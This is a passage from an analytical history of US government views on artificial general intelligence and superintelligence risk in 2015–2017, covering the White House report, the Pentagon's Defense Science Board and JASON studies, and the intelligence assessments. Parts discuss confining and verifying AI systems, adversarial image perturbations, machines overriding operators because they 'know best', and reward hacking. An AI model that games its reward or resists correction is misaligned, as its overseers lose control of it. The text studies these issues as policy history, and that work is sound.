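1. General AI is a much harder problem than narrow AI. A "broad chasm" separates the two, and decades of attempts to reach General AI by expanding narrow systems have made little headway.
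2. General AI is at least decades away. Officials attributed this view to the private-sector expert community and agreed with it, although one of their footnotes gives a range of expert opinion that begins in 2030.
3. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified.
4. The best way to prepare for long-term risks is to work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

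Conclusion: long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy and should not be its main driver.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If the right policies are the same either way, the government doesn't need to know how dangerous superintelligence would be, just as a driver doesn't need to know how icy the road is to decide whether to wear a seat belt. But the premise is much more plausible if General AI is far off, because officials can then begin with present problems and change course later. If they had expected General AI within five years, it would have been hard to argue that better privacy protection was among the best ways to prepare for it.

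In a letter at the front of the report, Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years.

The word "almost" in the third premise also matters. A government certain that superintelligence could never happen would have no reason to fund research on managing it. Officials did recommend such research in general terms, so the long-term concern had some effect on their proposals. They wrote that "prudence dictates some attention" to the possibility, which is a judgment about priorities and allows that the danger may be real.

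Officials asserted the third premise without testing it. They could have listed what a government that took the fears seriously would do, then checked how much of that list an unworried government would also want. The list could have included Soares's proposal to discourage a race between developers. The NSTC recommended that the United States exchange information with other countries and collaborate with them on AI research, but it did not discuss a race to build General AI.

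### Milestones and research

If General AI is decades away, the government has to notice when it gets close. The National Science and Technology Council admitted that long-range forecasting had a poor record. It cited a large review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. Another review it cited found that most predictions made between 1950 and 2012 put General AI about 20 years away.

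Officials still thought repeated surveys would be useful for showing whether expert opinion was changing. They cited the wider results of Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents gave General AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. Prediction markets and trends in patents and publications were other possible sources of warning.

They had also asked researchers at the workshops what signs would show that General AI was getting closer. The answers reflect three theories of how it might come about:

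- Narrow systems might gradually take on broader and less structured tasks. A milestone would be a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person.
- Researchers might unify methods that they had used separately, so that a single method worked where several had been necessary.
- Researchers might solve a specific technical problem. The most common suggestion was transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn another quickly. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian, with much less training.

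These milestones measure what a system can do but not whether people could control it. Nobody proposed a test of whether safety research was keeping up with advances in AI.

Three recommendations follow from this discussion. The subcommittee should monitor progress and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and should consider informing the public "when appropriate". The government should watch for milestones in other countries. Companies should keep the government informed about their progress and say when a milestone is likely to be reached soon. Officials proposed no duty to report, so the last recommendation depended on companies' goodwill. Most basic research was published openly in 2016, but officials warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive.

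The next recommendation is for more "basic and long-term AI research". Here "long-term" refers to research that takes many years to produce results, and the case for funding it is economic. Private firms spend too little on basic research because others share the benefits, so the government should make up some of the difference. Federal agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that "we do not have enough" of it. More research money could pay for work on control, but it could also bring General AI closer.

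The companion *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which Matheny helped to lead, was more specific about long-term safety. It made the safety and security of AI systems a research priority, including systems that might one day rewrite their own software. It called for research on how to confine such systems during testing, how to check that they still follow their designers' original goals, and how a machine could infer what its users value. Bostrom had proposed the last topic in his submission. The plan did not itself fund any research, but it gave federal agencies an official reason to fund work on the control problem.

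### Obama's interview

Obama gave his own view in an interview with *Wired*. According to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*, Obama talked with Ito and the magazine's editor, Scott Dadich, for over an hour in the Roosevelt Room of the White House in August, after the workshops had ended but before the report was out. *Wired* published the interview online on 12 October, the date on Holdren and Smith's letter.

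Obama told Ito and Dadich that he did not want his national security team to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", as quoted in Futurism's *Obama*. He wanted them to worry about hostile states and other groups using AI to break into computer systems. He thought this was much like existing cybersecurity work, except that defenders would have to improve because the attackers would be better equipped. He also said that most people were not thinking about the singularity and were asking whether a machine would take their job.

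The directive concerned people misusing AI, the same danger UNICRI's staff had described a year earlier. The word "yet" shows that it set priorities only for the time being, and Obama did not tell the team to ignore loss of control altogether. An informal account in a magazine is also not evidence of a written order.

Obama's remark about looking for benchmarks of general intelligence closely matches the NSTC's recommendations on milestones. He spoke of seeing general intelligence coming over "three decades, five decades", if it came at all. The interview took place two months before the report appeared, so he may have heard the idea from the officials drafting it. Both Obama and the officials assumed the signs would appear early enough to act on. Obama left the problem to a later generation, whereas Bostrom and MIRI wanted work on it to start at once because they expected it to take a long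 time.

Ito told MIT News that AI had become a matter for society as well as for computer scientists, and that people could not expect machines to "just figure it all out for us". He wanted people to build society's values into AI. This overlaps with the work on value learning that Bostrom and Goodfellow had recommended, though Ito was not speaking specifically about superintelligence.

### Two replies to the report

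MIRI's staff called the result "very promising". They welcomed the White House's substantive discussion of AGI and found its policy recommendations on the subject reasonable. They noted that officials had acknowledged the debate about AI risk, discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and cited a paper on the history of AI predictions that MIRI had helped produce.

MIRI's reading was accurate but generous. Its staff highlighted the sentence about investing in research on longer-term capabilities and their challenges, but that sentence comes from the discussion of General AI and is not one of the report's 23 formal recommendations. None of those recommendations mentions superintelligence or research on how to control it. MIRI also had reason to be encouraging, since it wanted officials to keep talking about the subject. Still, it had asked for technical research and no broad regulation,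 and the White House had moved some way in that direction.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard was much less satisfied. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) wrote that OSTP had likened AI's promise to advances in mobile computing, when it should have compared it to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that because human minds have a physical basis, technology will eventually produce brains as good as ours and then better ones. He suspected that officials knew this and had played it down to avoid alarming the public.

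The evidence for this charge is thin, and Hibbard gave none for his suspicion about the officials' motives. Officials did write that "many have compared" AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing, as Hibbard acknowledged. But the comparison introduces a chapter on uses of AI for the public good, such as better hospital care, and does not estimate the effects of General AI. The passage on General AI mentions human extinction, which officials would probably have left out if they had wanted to avoid alarm.

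His complaint is stronger if it is about how much space each topic received. General AI takes up about a page of the main discussion, plus the section on milestones. Officials gave far more space to self-driving cars, drones, jobs and education, and nearly all of their recommendations would make sense even if AI never became more than a useful tool.

Hibbard also proposed a public right to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems. He expected wealthy people to buy larger artificial brains and use them to become wealthier, until the most intelligent minds spoke languages that ordinary people could not follow. The danger in this scenario, as for Sepehri, comes from the machines' owners and does not depend on a machine having the wrong goal.

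He expected two objections. The first was that openness might help criminals build dangerous AI, so he wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, much as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second was that companies and armed forces would lose their competitive advantage, but he thought the government should defend the public's right to know against them. He cited Volkswagen, which used secret software to cheat on emissions tests, as a reason not to rely on trade secrecy even among respectable firms.

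The NSTC's proposals were far weaker. It asked agencies to check that AI systems bought with certain federal grants were sufficiently transparent, and it left public reporting on milestones to the subcommittee's discretion. Hibbard was right about that difference, and it counts against the claim that the same policies would suit a government whether or not it was worried. Few officials who thought the fears were unfounded would set up a worldwide programme to detect powerful AI systems, but those who took the fears seriously might well want one to start before General AI arrived.

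## What did the Pentagon's scientific advisers conclude?

Two groups of scientists advised the Pentagon on AI in 2015 and 2016, and neither thought superintelligence should affect the department's plans. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) urged the military to adopt autonomous systems faster and treated warnings about dangerous machines as a threat to public acceptance. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) answered direct questions about AGI. It saw no sign of a revolution in AGI and reported that most computer scientists found the talk of existential threats "at best uninformed". But it also found that nobody had a mature way to verify the deep-learning systems the Pentagon was keen to use.

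### The study of autonomy

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, ordered the board's study in a memo dated 17 November 2014, according to Inside Defense. Tucker (2014) quoted its main questions in *The Military’s New Year’s Resolution for Artificial Intelligence*. Kendall asked what machines could not yet do on their own, when people had to step in, and how the military could expand its use of autonomy "in the near term as well as over the next 2 decades". He asked about social as well as technical limits. Kendall did not ask whether advanced machines might escape human control in the passages Tucker quoted.

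Tucker introduced the study as if superintelligence risk were the main issue. He recounted Musk's and Hawking's warnings, described Bostrom's book, and suggested that the board might confirm or refute "some of our worst fears" about AI. A defence official close to the project described a more modest aim to him: "We want a real roadmap for autonomy".

Tucker also described a different worry. The ethicist Wendell Wallach and his co-author Colin Allen had argued that a machine does not need to be very intelligent to be dangerous if people give it authority over life-and-death decisions. One of their examples was a semi-autonomous cannon that malfunctioned in South Africa in 2007 and killed nine soldiers, although early reports disagreed about whether the fault was in the software. The board ended up studying a problem much closer to this worry than to Bostrom's.

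Twenty-five people briefed the board between February and July 2015, including Kendall, Robert Work, two generals, and speakers from IBM, NASA and Rolls-Royce. None came from an organisation devoted to long-term AI risk. The Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015) announced a closed session in Irvine, California, for the last two weeks of August. The board finished gathering evidence that month, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but security reviewers did not clear the report for publication until June 2016.

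The board made 26 recommendations. Eleven were about how the department designs, buys, tests and governs autonomous systems, and the members considered these more urgent than any single programme. Ten proposed experiments and prototypes, including a minefield of lethal autonomous underwater vehicles. The last five were "stretch problems" meant to attract companies and universities that did not usually work for the Pentagon. One was to produce a complete plan for air attacks within an hour of choosing the targets. At the time, the core of the plan alone took 12 hours and up to 50 people.

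Companies were developing autonomous technology for commercial markets, where both allies and adversaries could buy it. The board therefore concluded that the United States would lose its military advantage if it did not put autonomy into use quickly. The "potential perils" it mentioned were mostly things an enemy might do, such as deceiving an autonomous system or deploying a better one.

### Trust in machines that learn

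The Defense Science Board considered trust the central obstacle to wider use. A commander will not send a machine on a mission without good reason to believe it will behave as intended, and will misuse one that seems more reliable than it is. The board therefore wanted people to be able to observe what a system was doing, predict what it would do next, and examine a record of its reasoning afterwards. It also wanted systems to be "directable", meaning that people or other machines could correct or stop them.

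Directability resembles what Russell and colleagues called control in their research agenda. But the board was thinking of machines that break down, meet conditions their designers did not foresee, or come under attack. It did not consider whether a capable machine might have its own reason to resist correction.

The board came closer to that subject in a passage on goals. It wrote that many airliner accidents linked to automation in the 1990s happened because the crew and the flight computer were trying to do different things. For example, the pilots might be trying to stay on the approach to the runway while the computer was trying to abandon the landing. The computer was working properly in such a case, but it was pursuing a goal the crew did not share. The board proposed training people better and building machines that were more aware of what their operators were trying to achieve. It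 treated the mismatch as a teamwork problem that a shared understanding would usually solve.

Software that learns is harder to trust because it changes after engineers have tested it. The board wrote that nobody can test such software exhaustively, and that there may be no single correct answer to check its output against. Pentagon officials were used to testing a weapon during development and again before deployment, then expecting it to work. The board wanted them to keep testing learning systems for as long as they were in use. Engineers would run thousands of simulated cases and then check the most extreme ones in the real world, while "red teams" would attack the system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses.

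One proposal was to put a simulator on board the robot. The robot would simulate each command before carrying it out, and refuse if the result broke a set of rules. This could stop both accidents and malicious orders, but only if engineers knew which rules to write and the simulator was accurate.

The board also suggested that people could be a model for qualifying machines, since people learn on the job and the military still trusts them. It offered this only as a starting point for research. But the board had noted in an earlier chapter that a machine's reasoning may follow "a strikingly different path" from a person's. If so, a machine and a soldier could pass the same tests and then behave very differently in a situation new to both.

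In its discussion of cyber attacks, the board accepted that designers might sometimes let a machine take control from a person to protect people or equipment, because its orders contradicted each other, or because "it believes it knows best". The board said people would call such a machine "out of control", a description it considered accurate but "emotionally loaded". Elsewhere it insisted that only people should be able to change the mission or the rules of engagement. The two positions are consistent if the machine overrides its operator only in ways that serve the mission people gave it, but somebody would have to verify that it does.

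### Why general intelligence was outside the study

The board defined autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to something allowed to act "within specific boundaries". An autonomous system chooses its own way to reach a goal within limits that people set, whereas an automated system follows fixed rules. The board added that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense.

Given this definition, the board had little need to discuss AGI. It wrote that developers could build very useful systems for specific purposes, such as software that searches large datasets for patterns, without solving "the long-term AI problem of general intelligence". Kendall had asked how to make greater use of autonomy, and the board answered that the military could get most of the benefit from narrow AI.

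The board did look further ahead in a table of projected capabilities, which it divided into sensing, thinking, acting and teamwork. These are some of its entries for thinking:

| Available in 2016 | Likely in the near term | Possible in the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based decisions on specific tasks | Recognition of anomalies | Definition of goals |
| Learning from training data | Generation of options | General-purpose reasoning |
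| Analysis of sentiment | Values-based reasoning | Judgment and intuition |

The table's right-hand column lists most of the abilities that separate AGI from narrow AI. The members accepted that machines might one day define goals and reason about anything, but they gave no dates for these abilities and made no recommendation about them. They were surprisingly optimistic about "values-based reasoning", which they expected well before general-purpose reasoning. Bostrom had argued that human values would be among the hardest things to build into a machine. The board may have meant something much simpler, such as following the laws of war, but the table doesn't define the term.

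Hawking's warning appears in a section on cultural, policy and legal issues. The board complained that prominent scientists and technologists were "attempting to promulgate the notion of dire consequences" from the rapid adoption of AI and robots. In footnotes to this sentence, it cited the BBC's article on Hawking, a July 2015 open letter about autonomous weapons, and arguments from Harvard Law School for banning such weapons.

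Hawking feared that machines would redesign themselves and replace humanity, while the campaigners for a ban were concerned about weapons that select and attack people without human judgment. The board did not reply to Hawking's argument. It worried that the public would confuse lethal weapons with harmless systems and turn against both, and it asked the officials responsible for acquisition, policy and public affairs to anticipate "cultural objections". This answered Kendall's question, since public opposition is one of the social limits on the use of autonomy, but it did not help him decide whether the opposition was justified.

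The trade press covered the study as military technology. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), published in late August, summarised it as advice to adopt autonomy more widely while protecting against cyber attacks and adversaries with similar technology. This was a fair description of the study, which fell well short of the verdict on humanity's worst fears that Tucker had thought possible.

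### What the Pentagon asked JASON

JASON had a different assignment. Its sponsor was Stephen Welby, the assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering, whose office was interested in AGI itself. In the statement of work, Welby's staff wrote that robots and other intelligent systems worked reasonably well in structured settings but poorly in the open and uncertain environments that mattered to the military. They wrote that to build versatile machines, "we must develop the science base" for AGI.

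The sponsor therefore asked about AGI mainly as something to build. This was also a disagreement with the Defense Science Board, which had said that the military could do without it. Welby's staff thought that narrow methods had reached a limit, and they wanted to know whether science was ready to go beyond it. They asked four questions:

1. Had researchers made the breakthroughs needed for a general ability to acquire and organise knowledge? "Generally speaking, no," the scientists replied. Recent progress had been enormous, but it was still happening one domain at a time.
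2. Could researchers build elements of general intelligence for reasoning, planning and solving problems in large, uncertain environments? The scientists pointed to self-driving cars in cities as a success in a partly unknown environment, but said that it did not come from any element of general intelligence.
3. Did researchers understand human social thinking well enough to build machines that users would trust, and that could represent a user's goals, plans and point of view? The answer was no on trust. On representing what users want, the scientists saw considerable potential, but added a warning about reliability.
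4. Many leading researchers had expressed concern in the open letter of January 2015. Could people trust AI agents to perform correctly, and could they verify and validate them with enough security and control to ensure that the agents "do what we want them to do"? The scientists replied that verification and validation were "at present, immature", and that the Pentagon had an opportunity to help make AI a true engineering discipline.

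The fourth question is the only one about danger. Its final words come almost verbatim from the open letter, and its terms closely match the four problems in the attached research agenda: verification, validity, security and control. Somebody in Welby's office had probably read both. An official who knew the letter only from news reports would have been more likely to ask about killer robots or human extinction.

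The scientists answered only part of the question. They addressed verification and validation directly, and covered security in their wider discussion of how easily an attacker can fool an AI system. They did not discuss control, meaning the ability to correct a system once it is running.

### Seventeen briefings

The JASON scientists heard 17 briefings on 27 and 28 June and 6 July 2016. Nine of the speakers were academics, seven worked for the government, and one, Peter Norvig, worked for Google. Every briefing was unclassified. The scientists looked only at basic research, and nobody told them about AI systems that the Pentagon was developing. Their report is therefore good evidence of what senior researchers were telling the Pentagon in public, but it does not cover secret programmes.

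The Pentagon's two studies and the White House's work on AI were formally separate, but they drew on some of the same people. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation, who spoke to JASON, had briefed the Defense Science Board in 2015. Two other JASON speakers, Brian Sadler of the Army and Marc Steinberg of the Navy, had been government advisers to the board's study. John Launchbury of DARPA spoke to JASON on 27 June and was one of the invited experts at the White House workshop in Pittsburgh the next day.

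Seven of the 17 titles mention general or human-level intelligence. Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University described "A Path to Human-Level AI", and John Laird of the University of Michigan spoke on reaching general AI by designing a cognitive architecture (a fixed structure for a machine's memory, reasoning and learning). Steven Rogers of the Air Force Research Laboratory called his talk "The QuEST for Artificial General Intelligence", which suggests the subject already had some support inside the Air Force. None of the titles mentions safety, control or existential risk.

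The last name on the list is Stuart Russell, who spoke on 6 July about "Prospects for General Intelligence". He co-wrote the research agenda that Welby's staff had apparently consulted, and was probably the speaker best able to explain why some researchers feared losing control of capable machines. Only the title of his talk is on record, so it is unclear how much he discussed that danger, if at all. The scientists thanked all the speakers for shaping their perspective but said that none was responsible for the conclusions. Russell's name on the list is therefore not evidence that he agreed with the conclusions, or that the scientists heard his argument and rejected it.

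The scientists did praise a different part of Russell's work. An international organisation uses 147 seismic stations to listen for secret nuclear tests, which it has to distinguish from a vast number of earthquakes. Russell and his colleagues wrote a program that calculates whether a new signal fits a model of natural events. The scientists reported a prediction that it would miss about 60% fewer nuclear events than the existing system, which relied heavily on human labour. They thought the Pentagon should support this kind of AI, which was specialised, useful for defence, and based on a model that people had written and could inspect.

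### "At best uninformed"

The best-known sentence in JASON's report says that claims of "existential threats" from AI seem "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. JASON attributed this view to others, but clearly agreed with it and defended it in the rest of the passage.

The advisers cited no survey to show what most computer scientists thought. They relied mainly on the conclusion of a Stanford study panel, known as AI100, that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind. Few researchers replied to the 2012 survey that Beckstead and Ord had described to the British government, so its median estimate of an 8% chance of existential catastrophe is unreliable, but it suggests that at least some well-informed specialists thought the threat was real.

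The scientists also gave a misleading account of the open letter. They wrote that its signatories "cautioned against dire consequences", cited a newspaper article about it, and then quoted Hawking on the end of the human race and Musk on "our biggest existential threat". Neither remark is in the letter, whose signatories had asked in mild terms for more research. In effect, the scientists dismissed what two of the signatories had said elsewhere.

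The scientists dismissed the threat partly because AGI was a very small part of AI, in both researchers and funding. They thought it attracted disproportionate attention because it interested futurists, science-fiction writers and the public. They were probably right about this in 2016, and the field's small size is a good reason to expect slow progress. But they also knew that a small field can grow quickly. They wrote that neural networks were "long a backwater" of AI until faster chips and larger datasets made them its most successful method, and admitted that nobody can be certain which neglected field will revive.

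Another reason was that the recent successes had come from deep learning, in which a program learns particular tasks from large sets of examples. The scientists reported that the error rate in one image-recognition task had fallen from 25% in 2011 to about 3% in 2015, compared with roughly 5% for people. In their view, a program could become superhuman at such a task without getting any closer to general intelligence. They thought that the revolution in AI had not extended to AGI, which deep learning might affect "only modestly".

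The scientists also thought the word "autonomy" was misleading people. It can mean free will, including the ability to set one's own goals, as a person does and an AGI might. It can also mean following rules, possibly complicated ones, in response to sensor data, which is closer to "automatic". They gave three examples of military autonomy: an unmanned jet that could land on an aircraft carrier, a robotic ship designed to follow submarines, and a South Korean sentry robot that could demand a password and shoot anyone who failed to give it. The scientists wrote that these were "not even a small step" towards machines that could set their own goals, and that the Pentagon risked confusing the public when it talked about "autonomous weapons".

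This distinction is useful against the worry that a drone will develop a will of its own. It is less useful against Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on a machine choosing its own final goal. The paperclip factory keeps the goal its designers gave it, and is dangerous because it is free to choose how to pursue it.

JASON contrasted rule-following with free will and left out the case in between, a machine that chooses its own course of action towards a goal. The Defense Science Board's definition allows for such a machine, since the board thought an autonomous system should be able to make that choice.

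### What AlphaGo showed

JASON's scientists used the history of board games to explain why impressive results are not necessarily steps towards AGI. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Many people had considered chess a test of subtle human strategy, but Deep Blue won by combining a modest amount of chess knowledge with very fast searching. That year *The New York Times* predicted that a computer victory over a human Go champion, unlike one in chess, would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming "as good as the real thing".

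AlphaGo did so less than twenty years later, and the scientists saw no breakthrough in general thinking. They explained the program as a combination of existing techniques. One neural network learned from a library of human games, and another estimated how good a position was. AlphaGo used these fast judgments to choose which moves to examine, then searched many moves ahead, much as Deep Blue had done. It also improved through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones raise its score.

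The advisers were right that AlphaGo could only play Go, but the example also shows how bad people are at judging which tasks require general intelligence. The advisers accepted this in one of their formal findings, writing that successes in AI keep moving the boundary between AI and AGI and will continue to do so.

This makes it harder to recognise when AGI is approaching. White House officials had proposed watching for milestones such as a robot that could do all routine housecleaning. If researchers reached that milestone with another combination of specialised techniques, JASON's scientists could say, as they did of Go, that it had not required general intelligence. They might be right each time, even as the number of things that only people could do became much smaller.

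### Why deep learning is hard to verify

JASON's scientists found that deep learning was weak on what they called the "ilities", qualities that engineers care about, such as reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability and resistance to attack. They gave a mathematical reason for this weakness.

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function:

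z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

output = max(0, z)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. In a deep network, the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. During training, the computer compares the network's answer with the correct one, calculates the error E, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

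new w = old w − η × (∂E/∂w)

The fraction is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η sets the step size. The computer repeats this for a very large number of examples. A network that won a leading image-recognition contest in 2015 had 152 layers and about 60 million weights.

Engineers can check the program that runs these calculations as they would any other software. The problem is the weights, which depend on the training examples, their order, and the details of the training method. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different weights and will probably give different answers in unusual cases. An engineer can't tell from millions of weights why the network gives a particular answer. The scientists concluded that a network's response to all possible inputs is "unknowable".

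They illustrated this with a photograph of a panda. A network identified it correctly, with 57.7% confidence. Researchers then calculated which small changes to the pixels would move the image most directly towards the network's category for gibbons, and added a very faint version of that pattern to the photograph:

new image = panda + 0.007 × pattern

The new image still looks like a panda to people, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Each pixel had hardly changed, but a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is made up of three million numbers, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the result.

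The scientists thought that a network would always misclassify some images, because there are far too many possible images for it to get every one right. The Pentagon could not tolerate in a weapon the mistakes that a company might accept in a photo-sorting app, and the scientists called the problem a "potential roadblock" to its use of modern AI.

Better testing would help only up to a point. Testers can measure a system's average error rate, but some errors are much worse than others, and the scientists noted that companies found it very hard to anticipate all the bad ones. This is a practical objection to the method Andrew Moore had recommended to the White House, in which developers list the possible bad outcomes and write a test for each. The scientists wanted the Pentagon's testers to look beyond the conditions in which they expected a system to work. They also suggested using neural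 networks as parts of larger systems, in which more conventional software would supervise them.

Like the White House officials, the advisers described engineering as developing from a craft through a commercial stage to a mature profession, a theory they took from the computer scientist Mary Shaw. They placed deep learning early in the commercial stage and warned that the nature of neural networks might make it "intrinsically difficult" for deep learning ever to reach the professional stage.

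The advisers' formal answer to Welby's fourth question was milder than their chapter on deep learning. The answer used the word "immature", which suggests a technology that will improve with time and money, whereas the chapter used "intrinsically difficult", which suggests a problem that might never go away. An official who read only the answers at the back of the report would have been more confident than one who read the chapter.

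### Advice on funding

The scientists made six recommendations. They told the Pentagon to follow and fund the areas of AI that were advancing fastest, support the development of AI engineering with a focus on the "ilities", and invest in data, computing resources and specialised chips. On AGI, they advised the department to keep its research portfolio "modest", because the field was not advancing rapidly at the time. They thought using AI to assist people was much more promising.

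Welby's staff, who sponsored the study, had written that the military needed a science of general intelligence. JASON politely rejected this premise, saying that the military could get what it needed without one. Both of the Pentagon's advisory groups held this view.

The scientists advised spending little on building AGI because of slow progress rather than danger, so their advice would change if AGI began to advance quickly. They did not propose any research on how to keep an AGI under control, though the government's civilian research plan had called in October 2016 for work on confining self-modifying systems and checking that they kept their original goals.

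The Pentagon's budget might not have made much difference to AGI, because companies could pursue it even if the military invested only modestly. The scientists found that, increasingly, only large organisations with huge datasets and many specialised processors could do the most advanced research. Training a single network could take from a day to three years on one processor. The scientists expected much of the military's AI to come from companies, and told the department to become a "smart buyer".

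### Can both conclusions be right?

JASON told the Pentagon that it could not yet verify modern AI systems, and in the same report dismissed the people who worried about AI as a threat to humanity. These positions are compatible if the first refers to the neural networks of 2016 and the second to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The networks could make terrible mistakes but had no long-term goals. A network that confused pandas with gibbons could make a weapon hit the wrong target, but it would not try to stop its engineers from retraining it. The existential threat came from AGI, which nobody knew how to build.

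The two conclusions stay separate only if deep learning does not lead to AGI. If it does, engineers will be building very capable machines with a method they cannot verify, and Welby's fourth question becomes much more serious. The scientists expected deep learning to have only a modest effect on AGI, but they did not claim to be sure. They also predicted that neural networks would become "an essential building block" of more complicated AI systems. An AGI might well be such a system, and it could then inherit the weaknesses the scientists had found in neural networks. They hoped that other parts of the system would supervise the networks, but gave no reason to think this would still work if the networks became more capable than the parts supervising them.

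Verification would not be enough by itself, either. Bostrom's paperclip factory would pass because it does exactly what its specification requires, but it would fail validation, which tests whether a system does what people need. The scientists treated both as tasks for a future engineering discipline and did not discuss what makes validation difficult.

Their account of reinforcement learning is an example. They explained that researchers give a computer a score to maximise and a set of possible actions, then let it experiment. A DeepMind program had learned this way to play Atari video games, and did better than people at about half of them. The scientists did not mention that such a program may raise its score in a way its designers did not want. Amodei and his co-authors had described this problem, using the example of a robot that disables its own vision, in the same month that the JASON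 briefings began.

JASON's scientists recommended to the Pentagon much of the reliability research that the open letter's signatories had wanted. They argued that military missions needed it, but did not accept that there was reason to fear for humanity.

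## What did the intelligence agencies and long-range planners say?

In public, the American intelligence agencies treated AI mainly as something that enemies could deceive or use against the United States. Their February 2016 briefing to the Senate mentioned General AI in one line, as something perhaps decades away, and did not discuss losing control of it. Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, thought about catastrophes more than most officials, but he said that badly engineered software concerned him more than rebellious machines. Two researchers gave the bluntest warning in a 2017 study for Matheny, which called superintelligence a potentially existential threat. They were giving their own views, not those of any agency.

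### The threat assessment of February 2016

Each year the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, gives Congress an unclassified assessment of threats to the country. James Clapper presented the 2016 assessment on 9 February, a month before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The written version appears in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2017). The assessment begins with a section on cyber and technology, which includes an entry on AI, though Clapper warned that the order of topics did not necessarily reflect their importance.

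The agencies distinguished narrow AI from General AI, which they said aimed to "replicate many aspects of human cognition". This is a less demanding definition than the White House used eight months later, since a machine could copy many aspects of human thought without matching people at everything. They then listed what might follow from wider use of AI:

- more vulnerability to cyberattack;
- difficulty in working out who was responsible for an attack;
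- better foreign weapons and intelligence systems;
- accidents, and disputes over who was liable for them;
- unemployment.

The agencies' main example was the stock market, where false data and "unanticipated algorithm behaviors" had already caused large swings because so much trading was automated. They expected adversaries to try feeding misleading data to other automated systems. This could damage critical infrastructure or a national security network, and the operators might not quickly understand what had happened. The agencies also saw benefits, including automated defence of computer networks. They thought the United States led the world in AI research but that research by foreign states was growing.

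They came closest to discussing loss of control when they mentioned accidents and unexpected behaviour, and their examples involved narrow systems already in use. They did not link any specific danger to General AI. In his spoken statement, Clapper devoted one sentence to AI, saying that it would let computers make autonomous decisions about data and physical systems and might disrupt labour markets. He spent far longer on terrorism, North Korea, Russia and the wars in the Middle East.

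The agencies probably said little about this risk in public mainly because they were writing about the next few years and thought General AI was much further away. Their focus on hostile foreigners may also have played a part, since a dangerous machine might come from an American company, but Clapper also warned the senators about the Zika virus and extreme weather, which were not the work of an enemy. The agencies may have said more in private, since the committee had scheduled a classified hearing on the same threats for later that week.

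### Who was responsible for the algorithms?

Cortney Weinbaum, a former intelligence officer working at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, thought the agencies were neglecting risks in their own AI. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Intelligence Agencies*, an article for the magazine *The National Interest*, Weinbaum (2016) wrote that the agencies' leaders had not decided who was responsible for the ethics of the AI their agencies created. According to Weinbaum, nobody had the job of anticipating how a new algorithm might go wrong. There were also no guidelines for deciding that a system was too risky to build, and nobody had the authority to make that decision.

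To illustrate the danger, she described a trick that high-speed stock traders use. A program floods the market with hundreds or thousands of orders to buy a stock. Other programs detect the demand and raise their prices. The first program then sells its own shares at the higher price and cancels the orders, all in less than a second. The trick works because its designers know how rival programs interpret the market.

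A foreign government might do the same to an American intelligence system. Weinbaum imagined talks with a hostile regime that wanted nuclear weapons. If the regime could manipulate the data an American system used to estimate the regime's minimum terms, American diplomats would enter the talks with a false idea of what it would accept.

Human supervision might not solve the problem. Analysts normally spend hours or days checking an urgent assessment with colleagues, but the advantage of an automated warning is that the government can act on it immediately. Weinbaum asked what the CIA should tell the president if a computer warned of an imminent attack and the human analyst disagreed. The Pentagon already had a directive on autonomous weapons, which by her account required that operators could intervene at any time. The intelligence agencies had nothing equivalent. She wanted them to set standards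 for assessing AI risks, name the people responsible for the assessments, and give someone authority over the programmes.

Weinbaum began by mentioning the "brightest minds" who had warned about AI, but her scenarios require only narrow AI and a clever adversary. Her claim that nobody was responsible is plausible, coming from a former insider, but she cited no document and the agencies could have had secret rules. Matheny later described reviews at IARPA that covered some of the same issues. Those reviews applied to research that IARPA might fund, whereas Weinbaum also worried about algorithms that other agencies were already using to interpret intercepted messages and identify suspects.

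### Matheny's list of worries

Matheny became IARPA's director in 2015, after holding several other posts there. He had a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health, and had worked at a biosecurity centre, the World Bank and Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Because of his time at the institute, he was one of the few senior intelligence officials who had encountered the arguments for worrying about superintelligence long before it became a public issue. At Harvard he described himself as a co-author of the 2016 federal AI research plan.

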